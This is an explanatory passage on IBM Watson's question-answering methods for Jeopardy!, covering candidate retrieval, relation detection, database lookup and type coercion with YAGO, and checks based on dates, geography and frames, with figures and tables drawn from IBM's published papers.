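Structured sources supplied fewer candidates. Watson queried its triple stores for entities with any link to the names in a clue, and for a few LATs, such as "country", it could take candidates from the team's complete lists. It also searched PRISMATIC, its store of counted sentence fragments, for common examples of the LAT. For a clue about a pair of sense organs that sea horses can move independently, the text searches failed to find the answer, but "eyes" was the third most common example of a sense organ in PRISMATIC.

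### Why recall came first

*Recall*, at this stage, is the share of clues whose correct answer is on the candidate list. The team aimed for about 85% recall within the top 250 candidates. In a later test on 3,344 unseen clues, which excluded puzzles and other special types, Chu-Carroll and colleagues measured 87.2% recall with all the methods combined.

No single method came close to that. Document search alone had a recall of 74.4% and passage search 79.4%. With either one alone, the system's accuracy was about 9 percentage points below the 71.3% it reached with all the methods combined. The team also tried a setup similar to that of many earlier systems, with one search engine, one query and the ten best passages. Accuracy was then 54.9% with the same scoring programs, so the variety of searches added about 16 points.

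The team accepted long lists full of wrong candidates because the scoring programs cannot recover a right answer that is missing from the list. Watson's accuracy is its recall multiplied by how often it ranks the right answer first when that answer is on the list. With a recall of 85%, it needs to rank the right answer first in about 70% of those cases to reach 60% accuracy, the minimum for the team's P@70 target. Extra candidates take time to score and make the right one harder to pick out, so the researchers set the length of each list by testing its effect on the accuracy of the whole system.

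Search failed for about three-quarters of the 429 clues whose answers did not make the candidate list, usually because the clue contained distracting detail. One clue mentions that the chef Mario Batali serves lardo, which comes from the back of "this animal's" neck. Batali's name dominated the results, and the search did not find the answer, "pig". In the other quarter, Watson found a relevant passage but did not extract the answer, often because the answer was a common noun or a verb, which was less likely to have a Wikipedia title or link.

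### Turning a clue into a database query

If a database already holds the answer to a question, looking it up can be simpler than searching hundreds of documents and sorting through the results. One clue asks which two states a traveller could be re-entering when crossing Florida's northern border. Ferrucci and colleagues write the relation in it as borders(Florida, ?x, north), where ?x stands for the unknown. A database that holds this information can return Georgia and Alabama.

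IBM's researchers had given up on translating whole clues into logic. Chu-Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had yet managed to do this reliably for unseen questions. Watson translated only the parts it could. An outside analysis, *Explaining Watson Polymath Style*, suggests that Watson gave up nearly all of the usual account of how a system understands a sentence by depending on retrieval. This fairly describes most of its searches, though the authorship rules above are an exception.

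Watson translated only part of the clue about *The Sting* into relations. For each of the two actorIn relations, a component called Answer Lookup found the actor in a source such as DBpedia or the Internet Movie Database and retrieved his films. It then combined the results and gave a higher score to films on both lists. Redford and Newman made two well-known films together, *Butch Cassidy and the Sundance Kid* and *The Sting*. The lookup could not choose between them because "depression-era" and "grifter" were not part of either relation, so Watson had to use text for the rest of the clue. Lookup was decisive mainly when only one film or person satisfied every relation, or when the relation itself allowed only one answer, as with the author of a book.

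In 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues reported that Watson could answer fewer than 2% of clues simply by looking them up. Part of the reason is that *Jeopardy!* clues involve a wide range of relations. The team wanted to find out which relations were worth detecting, but they could not count the relations in a set of clues without first being able to detect them. They therefore took 20,000 past clues with their answers, searched databases for any known relation between a name in the clue and the answer, and counted how often each relation appeared.

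The counts for Freebase relations had no strong peak. Even very good detection of the most frequent relations could help with at most about 25% of clues, and the benefit of adding more fell off quickly. The 25% figure is approximate. It may be too high, because a database link between a name and an answer does not prove that the clue is about that link, or too low, because the databases may lack some relevant links. But it suggests that no short list of relations would have been enough.

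### Text search against database search

The team also compared the two routes by building a simple system for each. One used only text search, with the titles of the retrieved documents as candidates and the search engine's scores as its confidence. The other used only databases and looked for entities linked to the names in the clue.

When each system had to answer every clue, text search got more of them right. But its precision was almost the same whether it answered all the clues or only those with the highest scores. A search engine's score measures how well a document matches a query, and it was a poor guide to whether the document's title was the answer.

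The database system had the opposite strengths. When it could recognise the names in a clue and match them to its entries, its confidence was a much better guide to whether its answer was right, so it was more precise on the clues where it was most confident. Its precision fell quickly as it answered more clues. Both systems were deliberately simple, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good either approach could become with years of work, but it helps explain why DeepQA kept both kinds of source.

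### Detecting relations by rule and by statistics

Every lookup depends on first recognising the relation. *Relation extraction and scoring in DeepQA* (Wang, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2012) describes two detectors. One consists of Prolog rules like the one for authorship, with 10 to 20 rules for each of about 30 relations. The team chose relations that are common in arts and entertainment clues, such as those linking directors to films, and general ones such as nationality and place of birth.

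The other detector learned to detect about 7,000 relations from examples, which its developers obtained by matching DBpedia's facts with the text of Wikipedia. Albert Einstein's infobox, for instance, lists the University of Zurich as an alma mater. The program finds the first sentence in his article that mentions both, which is about his PhD, and treats it as an example of how English expresses that relation. This produced 620,000 examples, about 20% of them wrong. If someone was born and died in the same town, for example, the program may mistake a sentence about the death for one about the birth. A classifier for each relation then learned from the words in the sentences, the grammatical path between the two names, and the names' types in YAGO.

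Running 7,000 classifiers on every passage would have been far too slow, and DBpedia lacks many relations. The researchers therefore scored passages using *relation topics*, which are weighted groups of relations that tend to involve similar words and types. In one topic, "doctoral advisor" has a weight of 0.68 and "doctoral students" 0.11, while most others are close to zero. The program describes the link between two terms as a list of numbers, one for each topic. It makes one list for the link between the focus and another term in the clue, and a second for the link between the candidate and the matching term in the passage, then measures how similar the two lists are.

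This can connect sentences that share few words. One clue is about a hockey defenseman whose career ended on 5 June 2008, and a relevant passage reports that a player named Wesley announced his retirement that day. The clue and the passage share almost no words apart from the date, but the player has the same relation to the date in both.

To test the detectors on *Jeopardy!* clues, Wang and colleagues collected 370 relations that they had confirmed by hand in a set of 3,508 clues. Precision here is the share of detected relations that were really there, and recall is the share of the confirmed relations that the detector found:

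| Detector | Relations tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, without filters | all in the test set | about 25% | 54% |
| Statistical, with filters | all in the test set | 59% | 46% |
| Statistical, with filters | nine common ones | 58% | 41% |
| Hand-written rules | the same nine | 83% | 41% |

The filters reject a detected relation if the clue has none of the words typical of it, or if it connects things of the wrong type. On the nine relations that both detectors cover, the rules found as many instances as the statistical method and made far fewer mistakes. But the statistical method covers thousands of other relations for which nobody has written rules.

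Wang and colleagues then measured how using detected relations affected the accuracy of the whole system. Using them to look up candidates raised accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using them to score passages raised it by about 0.6 points, a significant gain. These results are too close to show that either use is better in the full system. The difference was larger in a stripped-down version of DeepQA, where lookup added 0.2 points and passage scoring added 2.4.

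Lookup added so little partly because it often succeeded on clues that were already easy. The detectors found a relation in only 13.6% of the clues. The system already answered 82% of those correctly without the detectors, which helped with 16 of the remaining clues, about 90 in all. Passage scoring had more opportunities to help because it did not depend on the answer being in a database.

Chu-Carroll and colleagues report that the televised Watson used only the hand-written rules, largely because of performance constraints. The statistical detector's results therefore show what DeepQA could do in the laboratory and don't describe the system that played the match.

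### Why lookups failed

Chu-Carroll and colleagues estimated how often Answer Lookup should find the right answer by multiplying four figures. The twenty most common relations, mostly about entertainment and geography, occur in about 11% of clues. Watson detected the relation in about 60% of those cases, matched the name to the right database entry in about 80%, and had the necessary data in about 80%:

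0.11 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.042

On unseen clues, lookup put the right answer among the candidates 3.5% of the time, close to this estimate. That is higher than the 2010 figure of under 2%, perhaps because the system had improved, and perhaps because including the right answer among the candidates is easier than answering the clue.

The wording of clues caused the largest loss among the three steps. *Jeopardy!* writers avoid plain statements, and a clue may call a film "a hit", a usage absent from the statistical detector's Wikipedia training data. Even the 60% may be too high, since Wang and colleagues found a recall of 41% for the nine relations they tested. Systems for narrower subjects can avoid much of this difficulty. Aura, which answers questions in sciences such as chemistry from a large set of hand-built axioms, uses templates that limit how people can phrase a question, whereas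 Watson had to take clues as they were written.

Matching names to entries is a separate problem. Even when the relation is clear, the name may be ambiguous, or the database may list the person under another name. When Watson picked the wrong entry, the query could return an accurate fact about the wrong person. Wang and colleagues put the accuracy of matching both names and type words at about 70% in their tests. They gave this as one reason their statistical detector did much worse on clues than on Wikipedia, where the types of the two things were already known.

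Even a correct query can fail if the fact is missing. DBpedia did not record some US presidents as US citizens, for example, so a query for citizens would leave them out. Its facts came from infoboxes, and a volunteer filling in a president's infobox might see no need to state his nationality.

Fixing any one of these steps would have helped only a little. Perfect detection of the twenty relations would raise the estimate from 4.2% to about 7%, and perfect matching or complete data alone would raise it to about 5.3%. Even if all three steps were perfect, lookup would reach only the 11% of clues that contain one of those relations.

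## How did Watson check that an answer was the right kind of thing?

Watson's searches took little account of the answer type, so its candidate lists contained many things that could not be the answer. For a clue whose answer is a country, a loose text search also returns rulers, rivers and wars. After the search, Watson scored how well each candidate fitted the clue's type word, the LAT. About fourteen separate programs did this scoring, and together they added roughly five percentage points to Watson's accuracy. The most formal of them reasoned over the YAGO ontology.

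### The long tail of answer types

In the 20,000 clues that Ferrucci and colleagues sampled, the most common explicit type words were "he", "country", "city", "man" and "film". Even the most frequent one appeared in under 3% of clues, according to slides from IBM. Some of the forty most common, such as "part", "title" and "here", reveal almost nothing about the answer.

IBM's accounts give different totals. The count of distinct type words doubled from 2,500 in 2010 to roughly 5,000 in 2012, and the share of clues without one rose from about 12% (13% in the slides) to 15%. Welty and colleagues, who give the later figures, don't explain the change. IBM may have counted plurals, pronouns and vague words such as "form" differently, or changed the program that picks out the LAT.

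The distribution has a long tail on either count. Welty and colleagues write that more than half of their 5,000 words appeared fewer than three times, and that roughly 12% appeared once. The 12% is probably a share of the clues, which would mean that 2,400 words, nearly half of the 5,000, each appeared in a single clue. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that the next item will be new at roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen only once. About one in eight of the team's fresh clues had an unseen type word, which fits the estimate.

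IBM's older type recogniser covered fewer than half of the questions according to one passage in Welty and colleagues' paper and roughly 60% according to another, so at least about 40% needed some other method.

### Type coercion in four steps

A medical question might ask for a "manifestation" of a disease, with "difficulty swallowing" as one of the candidates. A fixed list of types is unlikely to include manifestations, because almost anything can be a manifestation of something, but it is much easier to judge whether this particular phrase could be one. *Type coercion*, or TyCor, therefore judges each candidate individually. Each TyCor component takes two strings, the LAT and a candidate, and estimates how likely it is that the candidate is an instance of the LAT.

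Linguists had already used the term "type coercion" for the way context can change how people interpret a word. In "she finished the book", for example, "book" stands for an activity, such as reading the book, rather than an object. Welty and colleagues call the shared name largely a coincidence, but they agree with the linguists that a word's type can depend on its context. Kalyanpur and colleagues mention two earlier systems, including QUARTZ, that also left type checking until late, but unlike Watson, those systems used the result to reject candidates.

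Every TyCor component goes through the same four steps. The clue in this example asks for an "emperor", and the candidate is "Napoleon":

1. **Entity matching** finds the entry for the candidate in the component's source. One name can belong to several things: "Napoleon" may be Napoleon Bonaparte, his nephew Napoleon III, a pig in *Animal Farm* or a pastry. One thing can also have several names, so the right entry may have a title other than "Napoleon".
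2. **Type retrieval** collects the types that the source gives for that entry, such as general and emperor.
3. **LAT matching** finds the type in the source that corresponds to the clue's word. "Emperor" usually means a ruler, but it is also the name of a moth and a variety of grape.
4. **Type alignment** compares the types from the second step with those from the third.

Each step returns a reliability score for its result, and the component combines these scores with Watson's confidence that it has identified the right LAT. Welty and colleagues report an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.9 for LAT detection on 20,000 clues, though another of the team's estimates was 0.8.

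The result is generally a number between −1 and 1. A positive score is evidence that the candidate has the right type, and a negative score is evidence that it does not. Zero means unknown, as when the candidate is missing from the source. The source therefore doesn't have to be complete, and a component that covers only films doesn't count against a candidate that is a river.

### The YAGO component

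The component that used YAGO began by matching the candidate to a Wikipedia article, and so to a DBpedia entry with YAGO types. Kalyanpur and colleagues give the rules and scores for the match:

| Evidence that the candidate refers to an article | Score |
|---|---|
| The search had already recorded the article along with the candidate | 1.0 |
| The candidate is exactly the article's title | 1.0 |
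| The candidate is an alternative title that redirects to the article | 1.0 |
| The candidate is an ambiguous name, and Wikipedia's page for that name lists the article | 1 divided by the number of articles listed |
| Links elsewhere in Wikipedia use the candidate's words and lead to the article | The share of such links that lead there |

For example, if Wikipedia lists twenty articles for an ambiguous name, each gets 0.05. The program can instead rank the matches by the articles' popularity. The team also tried matching candidates against DBpedia's lists of names. These were so messy that a search for things named "China" returned 1,000 results, and the team left this rule out of the typing tests.

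For type retrieval, the component looks up the entry's types. If a type is very narrow, such as companies established in 1898, it climbs the hierarchy until it reaches a type with a WordNet sense number, in this case Company.

To match the LAT, the program looks for YAGO types whose names contain that word. It ranks them by how common each sense is according to WordNet and by how many DBpedia entries have the type. Kalyanpur and colleagues do not describe this step as using the rest of the clue to choose a sense, apart from the hand-written file for ambiguous words like "star".

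The program also adds types that tend to go together. It measures the relation between type A and type B as the share of A's instances that are also instances of B:

relatedness = N(A and B) ÷ N(A)

Type B counts as related to type A if more than half of the things DBpedia lists as A are also listed as B. The measure is not symmetrical. In an invented example, DBpedia lists 100 astronauts and 10,000 pilots, and 80 people are both. The relatedness of astronaut to pilot is then 0.8, but that of pilot to astronaut is only 0.008. The program would therefore look for pilots too when a clue asks for an astronaut, but not the reverse.

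The final step, type alignment, gives these scores:

| How the candidate's type relates to the LAT's type | Score |
|---|---|
| The same type, or a subtype of it | 1.0 |
| Both have the same parent type, if the parent is deep enough in the hierarchy | 0.5 |
| A broader type than the LAT's | 0.3 |
| Statistically related, by the measure above | 0.25 |
| The nearest type above both is deep in the hierarchy | 0.25 |
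| Disjoint | −1.0 |

"Deep" means about six levels down. Without this condition, the shared ancestors would include types like Physical Entity, which cover almost everything, so they aren't evidence of similarity.

Kalyanpur and colleagues found that the 0.3 score for a broader type helped in practice, even though knowing that someone is a person doesn't show that they are a poet. It can help when the ontology is missing the narrower type, when an earlier step has gone wrong, or when the clue names a thing and the answer should be its type. The researchers chose all the scores and thresholds by hand after running the program on many test cases.

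A candidate may have several types, and the program keeps the highest score among them, which makes the check lenient. If the LAT is "star", Tom Hanks passes because the film sense of the word fits him, even though the astronomical sense doesn't.

### Ruling candidates out with disjointness

The component could return −1 only because the team had added about 200 disjointness statements to YAGO. Each statement also covers every subtype of the two types it names. Hypothetically, if person had 30 subtypes and geopolitical entity had 20, declaring the two disjoint would cover 31 × 21 = 651 pairs, including the original one. The actual statements covered about 500 pairs each on average.

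Mistakes would multiply in the same way. A statement that no organisation is a place, for example, would count against museums, which are often both. The team did not make every pair of neighbouring types disjoint, since some, such as painter and musician, can overlap.

Keeping the highest score also means that a candidate gets −1, the lowest possible score, only if every one of its types is disjoint from every type that matches the LAT. If one pair is merely unrelated and the rest are disjoint, the score is 0.

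### Three worked examples

Suppose Watson is checking whether "Napoleon" is an "emperor". For illustration, say it is 90% confident that "emperor" is the LAT, 90% of the links with the word "Napoleon" lead to the article on Napoleon Bonaparte, and the ruler sense of "emperor" scores 0.95. DBpedia lists Bonaparte under some narrow type for French emperors, and the program moves up the type hierarchy from there to Emperor. The types match, which scores 1.0. Kalyanpur and colleagues don't give the formula for combining the scores. If the program multiplies them, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 1.0, or about 0.77, which is good evidence that Napoleon is the right kind of thing.

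*Using ontological information in open domain type coercion*, a patent by Ferrucci, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2016), gives an example of a candidate that does not fit. The lexical answer type (LAT) is "country" and the candidate is "Albert Einstein". DBpedia lists Einstein as a scientist, YAGO has Scientist as a subtype of Person, and an added statement makes Person disjoint from Country, so the candidate scores −1. The patent describes several possible versions of the method, and Watson did not necessarily use all of them.

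The patent also has an example in which the candidate is "Washington" and the LAT is "state". Its illustrative scores are 0.9 for the political sense of "state" and 0.1 for the physical sense. The entries shown for the candidate are George Washington, at 0.7, and another person, G. Thomas Washington, at 0.2. The result is negative because George Washington is a person, and a person cannot be a political state. But if the clue is about the state of Washington, the ontology check counts against a correct answer. The error came from the matching step, where the program looked up the wrong Washington before doing any reasoning. The disjointness statement and the facts about George Washington are correct.

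### Types in plain words

The YAGO component could only use a LAT that matched a type in the ontology. Several other components skipped this matching step and kept the clue's word as it was. Their sources described things in ordinary English, so the alignment step compared one phrase with another.

Watson used Wikipedia's categories and lists to check a candidate's type. If a clue asks for a "Canadian metropolis" and the candidate appears in a list called "cities in Canada", the program first compares the head words, "metropolis" and "cities", using WordNet, where the main senses of "city" and "metropolis" are synonyms. It then compares the modifiers, "Canadian" and "in Canada". It returns the two results separately, since a candidate may be a city in the wrong country.

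Another component used the first sentences of encyclopedia articles. One clue describes "this publisher" who died in 1967 and put the "Time" in Time Warner, and Wikipedia's article on Henry Luce begins by calling him an influential American publisher. *オープンドメイン質問応答における typeとその資源構築* (Kanayama 金山, 2012), a paper from IBM's Tokyo laboratory, explains how the team collected such descriptions. A program parsed each first sentence and applied 23 patterns for its main clause, such as "X is Y" and "X is known as Y". Another 16 patterns handled phrases like "a species of Y" and "one of Y", in which the type comes later in the phrase. When a sentence gave several types, as many do for people with more than one profession, the program kept them all.

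This produced at least one type for 2.6 million of the 3.25 million Wikipedia pages and for 76% of the answers to 20,000 past clues. The plain "X is Y" pattern alone covered 71%. The collection is crude as an ontology because the types have no definitions or hierarchy. But encyclopedia writers and clue writers both describe things in everyday terms, so they often use the same words.

The text-based components were most useful for rare types. Kalyanpur and colleagues found that these components could handle words like "scarefest", which an ontology probably lacks, but did much worse than the ontology on the types it contained. Using both gave the best results.

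Watson's main TyCor components, as Welty and colleagues describe them, were these:

| Component | What it uses as evidence of type | Can it count against a candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| YAGO | The candidate's types in the ontology | Yes, if the types are disjoint |
| Closed lists | Complete lists for 50 LATs, such as "US state" | Yes, if the candidate is missing |
| Gender | The pronouns in articles about a person | Yes, if the genders conflict |
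| WordNet | The dictionary's own entries for species and a few famous people and places | No |
| Older type recogniser | Hand-made lists and patterns for over 100 types | No |
| Categories and lists (two components) | The names of categories and lists that include the candidate | No |
| First sentence | The description that opens an encyclopedia article | No |
| Passage | A type word next to the candidate, as in "Actor Tom Hanks" | No |
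| PRISMATIC | How often text states directly that the candidate is an instance of the LAT | No |
| Identity | Words in the candidate itself, as in "King Ludwig" | No |
| Lexical | The form of the candidate, if the clue wants a verb or a first name | No |

The identity component looks for the type word in the answer's own name, so that Watson would not miss that King Ludwig is a king just because he is not on a list of kings. The same test wrongly counts a sea horse as a horse. The type-checking components were of little use for clues with no type word. *Predicting Lexical Answer Types in Open Domain QA* (2012) describes a way to guess the missing word from PRISMATIC's counts of which words occur together, and reports that the guess was right for a substantial number of *Jeopardy!* clues.

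### Evidence against a candidate

Most of the components could only support a candidate, because a missing fact is rarely evidence of anything. Three had extra knowledge that let them also count against a candidate: YAGO had disjointness statements, the closed lists were complete, and articles about a person usually refer to them by one gender.

Kanayama describes how the team's program worked out the gender of the person an article is about. If the subject of the second sentence is "he" or "she", or begins with "his" or "her", the program takes the gender from that. Otherwise it counts the pronouns in the first paragraph and, if that doesn't settle it, in the whole article. Kanayama tested this on the 7,917 articles whose first sentence calls the person an actress. The program assigned a gender to 92% of them, and 99.8% of those came out as female. When it marked someone described as an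 "actor" as female, it was usually right. The program could also assign a gender to an article that wasn't about a person, because of pronouns referring to someone else, so it used WordNet to filter these articles out.

Watson scored gender agreement and gender conflict separately, so its training could give them different weights. A man's name is weak support when the clue says "he", since half of all people would fit, but strong evidence against the candidate when the clue says "actress".

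The patent suggests other sources of negative evidence. For example, if two types share no instances in a very large database, a program could infer that they are probably disjoint. This would save people from writing disjointness statements by hand, but it would be unreliable for rare types, which may fail to overlap by chance. The patent also describes deductions that support a candidate. If a clue calls for a "Canadian" and a database records that Wayne Gretzky was born in Ontario, a program could use a rule about nationality to infer that he is Canadian. The rule would sometimes be wrong, since people can be born in a country without being its citizens.

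### How accurate were the parts?

Kalyanpur and colleagues tested Watson's name matching separately from the rest of the system. They took 20,000 random links from Wikipedia, gave the program only the words of each link, and checked whether it found the page the link led to. Many cases were easy because the link had the same words as the page's title, but others were harder. For example, a link for Cape Bai Bung, in southern Vietnam, led to the page on Ca Mau Province.

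Precision was about 75% and recall 94.3%. The program returned 13 to 17 pages per link on average, so the precision figure must refer to its first choice. The right page was therefore lower on the list in nearly a fifth of cases and missing in about 6%. Ranking by popularity improved precision by only about one point.

Watson's matching during play could have been better or worse than in this test. One of the rules uses counts of Wikipedia's own links, which probably raised the program's score because the test was made of such links. But many of Watson's candidates came from a Wikipedia title or link, so the program already had the page for those.

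For type checking itself, the team took Watson's top ten candidates for 1,615 clues and judged by hand whether each was an instance of the LAT. Some clues had more than one LAT, so this gave 25,991 judgments, of which 67% were "no". The researchers then counted any score above zero as a "yes" from the component:

| Component | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 76.9% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
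| Wikipedia categories | 76.1% | 64.1% | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia lists | 73.3% | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| "Yes" from any of the three | 73.5% | 58.4% | 69.5% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "no" would score 67%. YAGO's reasoning scored about ten points higher. Based on the percentages, it answered "yes" about 8,900 times, of which about 3,200 were wrong, and it missed about 2,800 of the 8,600 candidates that did have the right type. Part of the problem is that any score above zero counted as a "yes", so a doubtful match scored 0.25 counted the same as an exact one. Watson used the actual scores, so it could treat weak matches as weak evidence.

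The simplest way of combining the three components, accepting a "yes" from any of them, raised recall by only 2.5 points over YAGO alone and reduced precision by six points. All three use the same name-matching step, so they share its mistakes.

Kanayama examined the same problem through the final answers. Watson generated 336,499 candidates for 3,508 clues, of which 3,269, or about one in a hundred, were correct. The table shows how many correct and wrong candidates received each kind of evidence. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

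| Evidence | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Share of all correct candidates | Chance of being correct, compared with an average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet type fits | 950 | 18,179 | 29% | 5.1 times |
| First sentence fits | 1,517 | 42,557 | 46% | 3.5 times |
| Gender agrees | 436 | 13,959 | 13% | 3.1 times |
| YAGO type fits | 2,104 | 86,067 | 64% | 2.5 times |
| Gender conflicts | 8 | 3,123 | 0.2% | 0.3 times |

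(Kanayama's own table gives 5.5% as WordNet's share of the correct candidates, which doesn't fit the counts beside it.)

YAGO supported more of the correct candidates than any other source here, but it also supported 86,067 wrong ones. Many of these were presumably not type-checking errors, because a wrong answer can have the right type. If a clue asks for a city and the answer is Paris, even a perfect type checker would also support London, Rome and Madrid. A good type score can therefore settle a clue only when a single candidate fits. WordNet's support was rarer and about twice as strong as evidence. Evidence of a gender conflict was rarer still, but it almost never applied to a correct answer, so it was a good reason to lower a candidate's score.

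A more elaborate ontology did not always produce better results. Kalyanpur and colleagues mention another component that combined DBpedia with databases of places, films and music, and linked them through an intermediate ontology designed for *Jeopardy!* It classified candidates with only about 62% accuracy and made no difference to Watson's performance in internal tests, and the team left it out of the final system.

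These results are a reason for caution about relying on a single ontology, even a large one. If Watson had required support from YAGO before accepting an answer, it would have rejected 1,165 of the 3,269 correct candidates, or more than a third. A lack of support was therefore weak evidence against an answer, and some of the support was wrong. Adding more types to YAGO would have fixed only some of the errors, because a program has to match a name to an entry and a word to a type before it can use the ontology.

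## What else did structured knowledge do besides checking types?

A type check cannot choose between two candidates of the same type, such as Cervantes and Thoreau, who are both male writers, or Argentina and Bolivia, which are both countries. To separate such candidates, Watson used dates, locations and short hand-written descriptions of common kinds of thing. *Structured data and inference in DeepQA* lists these, along with answer types, as the areas where structured sources helped Watson most. Watson also had a looser method that used counts of words and links to find connections a clue left unstated.

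### Comparing dates

One clue is about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. According to Ferrucci and colleagues, Watson's two most likely candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A program can separate them in three steps:

1. Find the date in the clue, 1594.
2. Look up the dates that a database records for each candidate. Cervantes lived from 1547 to 1616, and Thoreau was born in 1817.
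3. Compare them. Cervantes was in his forties in 1594, while Thoreau's birth was 223 years away.

Ferrucci and colleagues write that this rules Thoreau out. But a scoring program in DeepQA only supplies a score, so they presumably mean that Thoreau gets a low score, which the final ranking could in principle override. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because everyone alive in 1594 passes.

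The test also assumes that the date in the clue falls within the answer's lifetime. Another clue says that in May 1898 Portugal celebrated the 400th anniversary of "this explorer's" arrival in India. The answer is Vasco da Gama, who died in 1524. A program that only compared 1898 with his lifetime would count the date against the right answer, as it did with Thoreau.

Slides by IBM Research (2010) use this clue to show how several kinds of knowledge can work together on one passage. The passage reads "On 27th May 1498, Vasco da Gama landed in Kappad Beach". Apart from "in", the only word it shares with the clue is "May", so a search engine that counts matching words has little reason to prefer it. Watson could connect the two texts piece by piece:

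| In the clue | In the passage | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| May 1898, 400th anniversary | May 1498 | Date arithmetic: 1898 − 400 = 1498 |
| arrival in | landed in | Statistics on which phrases mean the same |
| India | Kappad Beach | A geographic database |
| this explorer | Vasco da Gama | The type check |

Histories usually date the landing to 20 May, but the error doesn't matter here because the clue gives only the month. According to the slides, even this evidence is not completely certain.

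### Comparing places

Watson's geographic reasoning covered containment, borders and direction. Containment is the simplest because it is transitive. Kappad Beach is in Kerala and Kerala is in India, so a program can conclude that Kappad Beach is in India without a separate entry for that fact.

Watson compared the coordinates of two places to work out the direction from one to the other. Ferrucci and colleagues give two examples: California is southwest of Montana, and the George Washington Bridge is north of the Lincoln Tunnel. The middle of California is about 10 degrees of latitude south and 10 degrees of longitude west of the middle of Montana. At those latitudes, a degree of longitude is only about three-quarters as long as a degree of latitude, so California lies about 37 degrees west of due south. This is within the southwest sector of an eight-point compass (22.5 to 67.5 degrees).

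Reducing a state to a point ignores its shape, which helps with everyday wording. Few people would object to saying that California is southwest of Montana, even though California's eastern tip is farther east than Montana's western edge.

The New York example shows that fixed compass sectors are still too strict. The bridge is about 26 degrees east of due north from the tunnel, so an eight-point compass would put it to the northeast. But both cross the Hudson, and New Yorkers think of the river as running north. A program that accepted only the matching sector would reject "north," a normal description. A score that falls gradually as the angle from due north grows avoids this. Ferrucci and colleagues don't say how much leeway Watson allowed.

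Information about borders can distinguish between candidates that both pass a type check. One clue asks for the country with which Chile shares its longest land border. Search-engine scores favoured Bolivia because news reports often covered its border dispute with Chile, but Watson correctly ranked Argentina higher. IBM's researchers illustrate this with an *evidence profile*, a chart that combines a candidate's many scores into a few groups such as location, popularity and passage support. Bolivia did well on popularity, but Argentina had strong support from location, from the passages and from the reliability of their sources. A list of Chile's neighbours would not have been enough, since it includes both countries and does not show that Argentina's border with Chile is more than five times as long as Bolivia's.

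Other clues require comparing several places. One asks which of the four countries without US diplomatic relations is farthest north. Ferrucci and colleagues treat it as a nested clue, in which the inner question identifies Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and the outer one asks which is farthest north. Their capitals' coordinates point to North Korea, since Pyongyang is at about 39 degrees north, Tehran at 36, Thimphu at 27 and Havana at 23. The answer to the inner question can change over time. The United States restored relations with Cuba in 2015, so an outdated database would still include it.

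Geographic scoring could run early because it needed only the clue, the candidate and a database. *Making Watson fast* (Epstein, Schor and colleagues) lists it among the scores that Watson computed before the soft filter, which kept roughly the top 20% of candidates for closer analysis. A location that clearly didn't fit could therefore help eliminate a candidate before Watson searched for passages about it.

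### Frames for countries and presidents

A *frame*, in the sense that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky made popular in the 1970s, is a description of a typical thing of some kind, with named slots for its properties. (PRISMATIC's frames are a different thing.) A frame for US presidents might have the following slots, here filled in for two of them:

| Slot | Theodore Roosevelt | John F. Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
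| Born | 27 October 1858 | 29 May 1917 |
| Took office | 14 September 1901 | 20 January 1961 |
| Predecessor | William McKinley | Dwight Eisenhower |
| Successor | William Howard Taft | Lyndon Johnson |
| Age on taking office | 42 | 43 |

A program can compute the last row from the first two. This would answer the question of how old the youngest US president was when he took office, an example from Chu-Carroll and colleagues' paper on implicit relationships. The program subtracts the dates for every president and takes the smallest result, 42. Text search could easily go wrong, because many passages describe Kennedy as the youngest man *elected* president.

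Frames can also record a fact once for a whole class, such as that every US president is a US citizen. A program can then apply the fact to each president, which would fill the gaps in DBpedia's citizenship records. Watson also had complete lists of presidents and countries, but these contain only the members and none of their properties.

Countries and presidents were good choices for hand-written frames because both are among the most common answer types. But clues used so many different type words, most of them rare, that these two frames could supply the answer in only a few percent of clues. They could also help with clues that mentioned a country or president but had some other answer.

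### Links the clue leaves out

In *Jeopardy!*'s "Common Bonds" category, a clue lists several things, usually three, and the answer is what they share. For "Bobby, bowling, rolling" it is pins. An ontology might help with "grinder, hero, submarine", since all three are kinds of sandwich. But no type hierarchy would group "your legs, your T's, the Rubicon", where the answer is things you cross. Chu-Carroll and colleagues therefore ignored the kind of relation and measured only its strength, using spreading activation, which starts from one concept and collects those most closely related to it.

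The method is older than Watson. Earlier researchers usually applied it to a *semantic network*, a hand-built map in which "dog" links to "mammal" and "wheel" to "car". Watson used larger and less orderly resources:

- **Short word sequences.** The team collected runs of five words from Wikipedia and a large archive of newswire text. They removed very common words such as "the" and dropped sequences that appeared fewer than five times. "JFK" often appears close to "airport" and "assassination", and almost never close to "modem".
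- **PRISMATIC.** This store can connect words that are far apart in a sentence. In "Ford did not act hastily but did finally pardon Nixon", the two names are too far apart for a five-word window, but PRISMATIC records Ford as the subject of "pardon" and Nixon as its object.
- **Wikipedia's links.** Pages that an article links to are usually about related things. This resource gave no degrees of relatedness, because Wikipedia normally links a term only once in an article.

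For the word sequences, Watson used a standard measure called the normalized Google distance. If f(x) is the number of sequences that contain x, f(x, y) the number that contain both terms, and N the total number, then:

distance = (log of the larger of f(x) and f(y) − log f(x, y)) ÷ (log N − log of the smaller of f(x) and f(y))

Suppose there are 1,000,000 sequences, and "JFK" appears in 1,000 of them, "airport" in 10,000, and both in 500. Using base-10 logarithms, the distance is (4 − 2.7) ÷ (6 − 3), or about 0.43. If "modem" also appears in 1,000 sequences but only one of them contains "JFK", the distance is (3 − 0) ÷ (6 − 3) = 1. A smaller distance means a closer relation. When two terms never appeared together, the program used a small default count, since zero has no logarithm.

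### Common bonds

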